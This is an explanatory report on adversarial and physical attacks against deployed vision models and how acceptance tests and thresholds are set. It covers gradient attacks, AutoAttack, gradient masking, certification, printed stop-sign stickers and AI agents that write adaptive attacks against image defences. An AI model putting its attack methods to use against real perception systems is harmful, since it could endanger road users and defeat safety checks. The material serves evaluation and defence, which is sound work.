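# Adversarial and physical attacks on deployed vision and sensing models: how they are tested and how thresholds are set

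## Adversarial examples, physical attacks and acceptance tests: the basic concepts

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers have built them against spam filters, speech recognisers and malware scanners, but the classic case is a photograph with changes in brightness too small for a person to notice.

Models that interpret images are also built into products, where they detect stop signs for a car or compare a face with a passport photo. An attacker usually cannot edit the image file in such a product, because the model gets its input from a camera. He must instead use a physical attack, which changes the object, the scene or the light so that the sensor records the altered input. A digital attack changes the pixel or sensor values directly, after capture. Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or certify such a product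 needs to know how often attacks on it succeed and what success rate is too high. An acceptance test is a test whose result settles that decision, and its threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny changes that would change the label to "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied.

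### The definition, and why small changes add up

An attacker starts with an image x, its true label y, and a loss L that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change d that makes L(x + d, y) as large as possible while keeping each element of d between −ε and ε and x + d a valid image. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. A common value is 8/255, which allows each colour channel of each pixel to move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in its brightness range. The attack succeeds if the model gets x + d wrong.

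Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. Their method gives a distance for each image, while the version with a fixed budget gives a yes or a no, which suits a test with a pass mark.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a 3 per cent change in brightness can matter, using only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. To raise the total as much as possible, the attacker changes every input by the full budget, ε, increasing it where its weight is positive and decreasing it where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the total, so the score increases by ε times the mean absolute weight times the number of inputs.

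A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each input can shift the score by about 0.0003 on average, and all of them together can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In a two-class logistic model, which turns the score into a probability, that shift can lower the probability of the right answer from 70 per cent to 47 per cent, which flips the decision. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01, changes with random signs typically shift the score by about 0.017, or about 55 times less.

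Experiments show the same gap between random noise and adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the argument to carry over. They computed how the loss responds to each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This single step fooled one network on 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits. They used a large ε, 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, which they defended on the ground that the digits are close to pure black and white. When they trained the network on randomly disturbed digits, the error under attack stayed between 86 and 90 per cent.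 Whether linearity is the whole cause remains open; another possible cause is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. Either way, good results under random noise are very weak evidence of good results under attack.

### From the object to the decision

In a product, an altered input passes through several steps before it can affect what the product does. Suppose an attacker designs a pattern on a computer, prints it and sticks it to a sign or a vehicle. The printed colours differ from those in the file. Sunlight or headlights fall on the print, and a camera records it from some distance and angle, through a lens, on a sensor with a limited number of pixels. Software in the camera processes the recording before the model receives it. In a car, a tracker then combines the model's outputs over many frames before the vehicle brakes or drives on. *Visual Adversarial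 Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks that act before imaging as physical and those that act after it as digital.

Printing limits the colours an attacker can use. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the result 46 per cent less colourful than the colours they had requested. They also designed vehicle-roof decals meant to defeat aerial cameras. Restricting the designs to printable colours raised the attack's success rate on three of six models that label images pixel by pixel and lowered it on two of four object detectors, though the decals had little effect on any detector with either palette. These results come from rendered images with three test vehicles, so whether the restriction strengthens or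 weakens an attack could easily differ elsewhere.

Changes in lighting seem to stop relatively few adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed the brightness and contrast of adversarial images by computer. This undid fewer than 5 per cent of successful attacks for two of their three methods, and fewer than 20 per cent for the third. Blur, noise and image compression undid far more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the methods that alter the image in many small steps.

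A camera captures less detail of an attack pattern from farther away. Shrestha and colleagues designed a square decal 2 metres wide, made up of 256 by 256 dots. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the aerial image. Each pixel therefore covers a block of roughly seven by seven dots, and the image loses any part of the attack that depends on finer texture.

The effect of viewing angle on an attack depends on distance in ways that are hard to predict. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen, which happened in 45 per cent of all photographs. Within a metre, the success rate was 63 per cent nearly head-on but 0.19 per cent from more than 45 degrees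 to the side. Between one and three metres, the same steep angles gave 67 per cent, the highest rate in the test. Geometry alone hardly explains that jump, and with only seven objects, the mix of scenes at each distance may have contributed. Yuan and Zhang also tried the easier method of pasting the patch into clean images digitally, with the perspective adjusted. For the close, steep positions, this simulation predicted 60 per cent success, while the printed patch had almost none.

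The camera's own processing also affects whether an attack works. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) demonstrated attacks tuned to one camera's chain of tone mapping, sharpening and noise removal. The altered image fooled the classifier behind that camera but not the same classifier behind two other cameras. A test result therefore applies to the camera and model together, and a supplier who changes the camera has changed the tested system.

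Tracking, which comes after the model, filters out many isolated errors. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at the detector had to succeed in more than 98 per cent of cases before they affected an object's tracked path. But tracking is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. An attack designed to mislead the tracker worked nearly every time, with an average of three altered frames, while detector-only attacks succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. An attack can therefore make the model give a wrong output (component-level success) without making the complete product do the wrong thing (system-level success).

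The most effective digital attack may not be the most effective physical one, because each step between the digital file and the classifier can alter the attack. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and ran the classifier on the photographs, using 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. Their strongest digital method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1 per cent on the digital files but only to 60 per cent on the photographs. With their crudest method, accuracy was 36 per cent on both. They suspected that printing destroyed the delicate combinations of pixel values that the stronger method relied on.

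An attacker can also account for the chain of printing, photographing and cropping when computing the attack. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) write the distortion from these steps as a function d, so that the model receives d(x + δ) instead of x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the attacker's change. With a budget of 4/255, an ordinary digital attack fooled the classifier on all six test images as files, but on only three when they were printed. When the researchers printed and photographed the images after every step and corrected the attack accordingly, it fooled the classifier on all six printed images, but on only three as files. The reversal is clear, although the experiment used only six images, one printer and one phone.

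Unlike these invisible attacks, most physical attacks give up the small per-pixel budget and visibly change a limited area. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) made the printed patch the standard form. Placed anywhere in a scene, the patch makes a classifier ignore everything else, and the attacker can design it without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects present. The constraints are then the patch's size, position and printable colours, and whether a passer-by would find it odd. A per-pixel limit such as 8/255 doesn't cover any of these.

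Digital tests are also easier to run in large numbers and to repeat exactly. Kurakin and colleagues used 50,000 images in their digital comparison but 102 printed images per setting, and no two handheld photographs are identical. When Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, someone had incorrectly reassembled the marker frame used to locate the camera, so they had to work out distances from the known length of the models. Simulation avoids such problems but may not match reality. Yuan and Zhang report that their reconstructed scenes agreed with the real photographs to within one percentage point overall, but this is partly because errors offset each other. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, the attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time in the reconstruction and 25 per cent with the real patch.

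### What the attacker knows and what the tester knows

The usual terms for an attacker's level of access come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

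One of the two main black-box attacks is the query attack, in which the attacker submits inputs to the target, reads the outputs and improves the input step by step. Some systems return confidence scores, which reveal even small improvements. Others return only the final label, which makes the search harder. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many to an online service is easy, but it takes much more work when each query requires a new print and another drive past it.

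In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an input on a surrogate model they have, then uses that input against the target. This works because models often share weaknesses, though how often varies enormously. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits between small networks, the error on the receiving model ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls transfer between models the most critical hurdle left for physical attacks. An attack's success on the surrogate also doesn't reliably predict its success on the target. Shrestha and colleagues designed one roof decal with full access to a model called SegFormer-B0. It beat an ordinary decal of the same size by 10 percentage points on that model, by 1 point on a larger version of it, and by 49 points on an unrelated model that was not used in the design.

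A tester may need more access to the model than the expected attacker has. If a car maker expects attacks from strangers with stickers and commissions a black-box test, a pass is hard to interpret. The car may be robust, or the tester may have picked a poor surrogate or run out of time. The test also lasts perhaps a few weeks, while the car will be on the road for years, during which weights can leak and attacks can improve. White-box access partly makes up for these limits. Vassilev and colleagues give testing against a worst-case adversary as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and they stress adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. One study they cite used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences.

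However, a white-box test can fail a product for a weakness that no plausible attacker would find. In a study described in the same taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A sensible test report therefore states the evaluator's access and the attacker's access separately, as Yuan and Zhang do. Their evaluator has many clean photographs from which to reconstruct the scene, while their attacker makes one patch from one view and cannot adjust it afterwards.

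### What an acceptance test fixes in advance

A research paper can report whatever the experiment found, but an acceptance test has to produce a decision that neither the supplier nor the buyer can reinterpret in its own favor. They therefore need to settle six things before the first run. For a stop-sign detector in a delivery van, these might look like this.

1. The threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. He might want a hiding attack, which stops the system from detecting a sign that is there, or an appearing attack, which makes it detect one that is not. He might have one printed sheet covering at most a fifth of the sign.
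2. The attack set, including whether the tester may adapt attacks to the van's defences, and a harmless sheet of the same size for comparison.
3. The effort allowed, in queries, prints, computing time or days. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues with a budget of 16/255, the attack needed five rounds of printing and photographing to bring accuracy to zero. A tester who had stopped earlier would have recorded a more robust classifier.
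4. The unit of counting: what is one attempt, and what makes it a success?
5. The conditions: distances, angles, speeds, light, camera and software version. The patches of Yuan and Zhang could have yielded 0.19 or 67 per cent, depending on where the photographer stood.
6. The threshold, stated for that unit and those conditions.

No general source supplies the last item, the pass threshold. Vassilev and colleagues state that they make no recommendation on the level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application. Whoever commissions the test has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards some grouping of them will nearly always pass.

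### One run, several success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose three vans each approach an altered stop sign ten times, and the camera records 40 frames per approach, or 1,200 in all. On eight of the first van's approaches, the detector misses the sign in the last 12 frames before the braking point, and the van fails to stop. The same happens on one of the second van's approaches. The detector also misses the sign in 12 isolated frames on other approaches, without harm. The success rate is 10% counted by frame, 30% counted by approach, and 67% counted by van, if the attack succeeds on any van that fails to stop at least once.

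| Unit of counting | Successful attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame in which the detector misses the sign | 120 | 1,200 | 10% |
| Approach on which the van fails to stop | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| Van that fails to stop at least once | 2 | 3 | 67% |

If the threshold is 15 per cent with no stated unit, this product passes or fails depending on the unit used. The rate per frame is not always the lowest. If the detector missed the sign in every other frame and the tracker bridged each gap, the rate would be 50 per cent per frame and zero per approach.

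The choice of test cases has an equally large effect. When Kurakin and colleagues printed attacks on randomly chosen images, the crude method with a budget of 16 brightness steps made the classifier wrong in 64 per cent of photographs. The figure rose to 95 per cent when they let the attacker pick images that the classifier normally got right and whose altered versions had already fooled it with high confidence as files. For the finest method, the same selection reduced success from 40 to 12.5 per cent, perhaps because the most confident digital attacks were also the most fragile. They also discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all the corner markers, usually 3 to 6 per cent. That is harmless in a study of printing, but in an acceptance test someone has to decide beforehand whether an unusable recording counts as a failure, counts as a pass or must be repeated.

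In the crude method's random sample, the classifier also got 20 per cent of the clean photographs wrong, so the attack cannot account for the whole 64 per cent. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, is also lowered by these ordinary errors. Shrestha and colleagues exclude them by counting only vehicles that the model had found without the decal. If it had found none, they report the rate as undefined rather than zero. They also subtract the rate for a plain design of the same size, to measure what the attacker's skill added. On one detector the optimised decal succeeded in 6.8 per cent of cases and the plain one in 4.9, so most of the apparent effect came from having any object on the roof. For a safety decision the subtraction can mislead, because a van that misses a sign under a plain sticker has still missed the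 sign, and only the raw rate includes that hazard.

A test can also be smaller than its image count suggests. The 2,534 views in that study show only three vehicles, and repeated views of one parked truck are not independent observations, as the paper notes. In the invented run above, the 1,200 frames come from three vans, and one van accounts for eight of the nine failures. For conclusions about the whole fleet, that run provides only three observations.

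## White-box testing of image classifiers on a fixed benchmark

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, deer and truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks 98 defended classifiers by robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The test is white-box because the attacker has the model's weights. The perturbation budget is 8/255. For comparison, the list includes a network trained without a defence, which classifies 94.78 per cent of the clean images correctly and 0.0 per cent of the attacked ones.

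### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest attack is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, which researchers now call the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L rises as each of the image's 3,072 input values rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry:

d = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a robin. VGG-19 recognises the bird with 98.23 per cent confidence, but misclassifies it after one FGSM step at 4/255.

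A single step works best if the gradient stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. In a neural network it usually changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this version:

1. Start with a random change d inside the budget.
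2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image, x + d.
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round replaces d with clip(d + α · sign(∇L(x + d, y))), where "clip" limits every entry to the range from −ε to ε. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and one pixel is 7 brightness steps above its original value. If the gradient for that pixel is still positive, the offset rises to 9 and clipping returns it to 8. If the gradient has turned negative, the offset drops to 5, a correction that FGSM can't make.

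Defenders also use PGD in adversarial training, where they attack each training image and teach the network to classify the result correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

PGD also gives the tester several ways to go wrong, because someone has to choose the loss, the step size and the number of steps. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

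- The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and goes back to the best point found so far. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. The replacement divides the gap between the true class's score and the targeted class's score by the gap between the highest score and the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 therefore leaves this loss unchanged.
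- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, jumps to it, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the change fits inside the budget.
- The fourth, Square, is a query attack and needs no gradients. It picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel there to the limit of the budget, up or down, and submits the result. If the true class's lead shrinks, it keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search proceeds, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

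An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools images 1 to 3 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 5, each has a success rate of 30 per cent, but together they bring robust accuracy down to 50 per cent. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, 40 steps of PGD alone tend to give a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, with much less computation. This difference applies to networks with usable gradients.

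### How a weak attack passes a bad defence

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels, 17 brightness steps apart, before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. The tester then records a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, which makes the defence look perfect.

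Rounding pixel values to levels 17 steps apart may not weaken the attack at all. Suppose the attacker brightens a pixel by 8 steps. If its original value is above the nearest level, it now rounds to the next level up, and the network's input changes by 17. Otherwise, the input doesn't change. When pixel values are spread evenly, 8 in 17 move up a level, so the average change is 8/17 × 17, or 8 steps, the same as without rounding. In a linear model, the attack would shift the score just as far on average. To find the attack, the attacker only has to compute the gradient as though the rounding were absent, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

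Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Defences that do this can score very well. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled 75 implementations of image defences and calculated that their average accuracy would be 85.8 per cent under an "attack" that returned every image unchanged.

They also describe masked or obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims. They count eight defences broken by Athalye and colleagues in a 2018 audit and thirteen broken by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. Over thirty peer-reviewed defences have failed in later analyses. These counts don't give a failure rate, because auditors choose which defences to attack and have little reason to write a paper about the ones that survive. Two defences near the bottom of RobustBench's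 list were published at major conferences. One, from ICCV 2019, has 89.16 per cent clean accuracy and 0.28 per cent robust accuracy, and the other, from ICLR 2020, has 93.79 and 0.26 per cent.

AutoAttack can also miss masking. In the four cases below, researchers added a component to an already robust network. Three come from the CIFAR-10 list and one from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

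| Added component and base network | Robust accuracy of the base network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

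Each addition seemed to gain between 1 and 5 points under AutoAttack but scored below its base network under a stronger attack. PGD with BPDA bypassed MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The stronger attack on the neural ODE block was a transfer attack, in which the tester computed the altered images on the base network and passed them to the defended one.

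The choice of attack changes which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust of all because it scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but it ranks second under the strongest known attack.

### The checks an evaluator runs

Several checks can expose a weak attack before anyone relies on its result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, describes many of them.

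1. Run more steps. If doubling the number of PGD steps still lowers robust accuracy noticeably, the attack had not finished.
2. Restart from other random points. One defence on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, had 18.50 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One restart of the automatic PGD and 30 restarts of Square brought it down to 7.40 per cent.
3. Run a gradient-free attack. Square has less information than PGD and should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradient is probably misleading.
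4. Remove the budget. With a limit of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier without randomness must then give one answer for all of them, which is right for at most a tenth of this test set. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace a cat with a truck, so success must reach 100 per cent. If it stops at 80 per cent, the attack is broken.
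5. Design an adaptive attack. The tester reads the defence's code, finds the part that obstructs the standard attacks, and writes a new one that avoids it.

A test protocol can specify each of the first four in one sentence, and a laboratory can repeat them exactly, but the adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever writes it. For k-Winners-Take-All, an adaptive evaluation of a different network with the same defence found 0.16 per cent robust accuracy, so even the 30 restarts had probably missed many successful attacks.

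RobustBench partly avoids the problem by restricting which models it admits. They must give usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. The maintainers chose these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. A buyer can't assume that a commercial product meets these rules. If the product compresses images or adds random noise before classification, an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence of robustness.

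### Today's best score, and why 100 per cent is the wrong target

As of April 2026, a model from 2024 still tops the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images, and it reaches 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy. The attack therefore succeeds on about 21 per cent of the images that the model otherwise gets right. The oldest adversarially trained network on the list, from 2018, has 44.04 per cent robust accuracy.

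This robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel reports 99.50 per cent accuracy for the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, so the leaderboard's top model makes almost 13 times as many errors on these images. Part of the gap comes from the choice of network. The average defended model on the leaderboard is 12.01 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, but only 7.59 points less accurate than an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

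Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose all errors are equally harmful and the 99.50 per cent model misclassifies every attacked image, as RobustBench's undefended network does. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7 per cent of all inputs are attacks. For a stop-sign detector, some errors are far more harmful than others, so a much smaller share of attacks could justify using the robust model.

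Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far larger models and datasets could raise the score. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for the best possible training data, reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from their training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. In their fits E is well above zero, which corresponds to robust accuracy levelling off near 90 per cent. Merely reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is an extrapolation far beyond any model they trained, and a better training method could change it.

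Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified all 2,629 attacked images that the team's best model got wrong. The people were right on about 64 per cent on average, and GPT-4 on 44 per cent. The study assumes that the people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, which would make their accuracy on the whole test 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit for machines.

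The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one person with high confidence, still gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The others no longer showed any recognisable object. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they saw the attacked versions first, which may have made the clean ones easier. Still, each person's accuracy was at least 21 per cent lower on the attacked versions, and familiarity seems unlikely to explain all of that.

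A threshold of 100 per cent would therefore require a model to label some pictures "horse" even though they no longer look like horses. Without the 727 invalid images, the same model scores 79.49 per cent, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46 per cent. A test could use a filtered set like this, but the tester would have to fix the rule for identifying invalid images in advance and apply it without the supplier. The excluded images would also differ between models, because a white-box attack alters images differently for each model.

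### Lower bounds and proofs

A successful attack proves that the model has an adversarial example for that image within the budget, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, so further attacks can lower the 73.71 per cent but cannot raise it.

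Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, complementing the upper bound from attacks. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network can take under any change within the budget. If the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. RobustBench includes one verifiably robust model, from 2020. Its developers proved robust accuracy of at least 32.24 per cent, and AutoAttack measured 32.64 per cent, so the true value lies between those figures, which differ by about 40 images. But the model classifies only 44.73 per cent of clean images correctly, less than half as many as the leaderboard's top model.

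Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, can certify much larger networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would receive at least a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

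R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. For σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

That is not enough for the CIFAR-10 test, where changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 gives an alteration of length 1.74. To certify an image against every such change with the same noise, p must be about 0.99975. The system can only estimate p from samples, so a tester who accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong certificate needs over 27,000 noisy copies of a single image, and the classifier must give them all the same answer. Less noise would make the copies easier to classify but would require an even higher p. The proof covers only the stated budget, so it doesn't protect against a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

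### Adaptive attacks written by AI agents

Testing depends heavily on adaptive attacks, and few people can write good ones, so an automated attacker that takes little compute would be useful to testers. Attack algorithms already search for adversarial inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that simple, computationally light methods such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. An expert still has to adapt the code to each defence.

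AutoAdvExBench measures whether language-model agents can break defences against adversarial images. Of its 75 targets, 51 are implementations from real research code and 24 are from a self-study course. Carlini and colleagues rewrote those 24 to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within a set limit on how much each image may change. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on the originals. A partly robust model can therefore count as broken, for example one whose accuracy falls from 90 per cent on the original images to 40 per cent under attack.

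In early results, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and the full iterative attack succeeded on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. These failures are largely due to outdated software, so they aren't evidence that the defences are robust.

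The published version of Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37 per cent, compared with 87 per cent of the course exercises. The scores come from models of 2024 and 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do. *Claudini* (2026), a study of attacks on language models rather than image classifiers, reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. In an acceptance test, a successful attack by an agent is as convincing as one by a human expert, because anyone can check the altered images. A failed attack by an agent adds little evidence that the defence is robust, at least until agents reliably break defences that experts have already broken.

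### A budget that matches no real attacker

Critics object that nobody attacks a product within a limit of 8/255 per colour channel. A sticker can't control every pixel, and an attacker who can edit the file has no reason to stay within the limit. The closest match might be someone who uploads altered pictures to a content filter and wants them to look normal, but that person would rarely have the model's weights. The limit also doesn't guarantee that a picture looks normal, as the 727 invalid images show.

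Defenders of the benchmark can reply that a fixed budget makes results comparable. Every team uses the same images and budget, so a rise in scores from 44 to 74 per cent over six years reflects better models rather than easier tests. Outsiders can also rerun an attack and correct an inflated score.

The reply justifies using the benchmark to compare defences, but not using its score as a pass mark for a product. Only five of the 98 models on this list would meet a 70 per cent threshold. On RobustBench's other CIFAR-10 list, which limits the length of the alteration to 0.5, Bunzel finds an average score of 76.36 per cent. Neither list's limit is based on an estimate of what an attacker would do to a particular product, so a buyer who borrows the 70 per cent threshold can't know which risk it addresses. A poor score is more informative, because a model that fails against changes this small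 will also fail against an attacker who has the same access and may make larger ones.

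## Stickers on a stop sign: a test in the lab and from a moving car

A camera in an approaching car records a stop sign from a different distance in every frame. Researchers had no standard way to test a physical attack under such conditions when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) proposed a two-stage test in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The first stage used photographs taken from fixed positions in a lab, and the second used video from a moving car. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in 100 per cent of the lab images and 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from the video.

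### Designing the stickers

The attack, called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), is a white-box attack on a classifier f. The attacker chooses a wrong label y* and collects images x₁, x₂ and so on of a stop sign. Some are photographs from various distances and angles and in different light. Others are computer-made variations with a different crop, brightness or shape. A single change δ has to work on all of them, so the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

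λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

J is a loss that shrinks as the classifier's answer gets closer to the attacker's label. Tᵢ shifts, turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in image i. Averaging J over the images penalises a pattern that works from only one spot. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small.

M is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may alter the sign and a 0 everywhere else. To find good places for stickers, the team first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The changes clustered where the classifier was most vulnerable. The team drew sticker shapes over those areas and ran the attack again within the shapes. They made the stickers resemble graffiti, arguing that people expect it on road signs and ignore it.

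NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour c in the design, it multiplies the distances between c and every printable colour p, then adds up the products:

NPS = Σ_c Π_p |c − p|

If the printer can produce c exactly, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer has only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from black to white. The penalty is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for a mid-grey of 0.5, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for a grey of 0.8, and zero for a grey of 0.9.

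### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea of averaging over viewing conditions into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of light and camera noise. Each transformation t turns the attacker's design x′ into an image that the classifier might receive. The attacker then maximises

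E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where E is the average over T, P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, x. In practice the computer draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient of this expression for each, moves the design a small step in the average direction, and repeats with new transformations.

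The logarithm heavily penalizes a low probability from any one viewpoint. For example, a design that achieves a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.01 from far away has an average logarithm of −2.31. A design that achieves 0.6 from both distances averages −0.51, so the method ranks it higher.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a standard image classifier would label it "rifle". They took 100 photographs while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. For a printed baseball with "espresso" as the target, the classifier gave the target label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31, and the correct label in 10. It labelled ordinary versions of both objects correctly every time.

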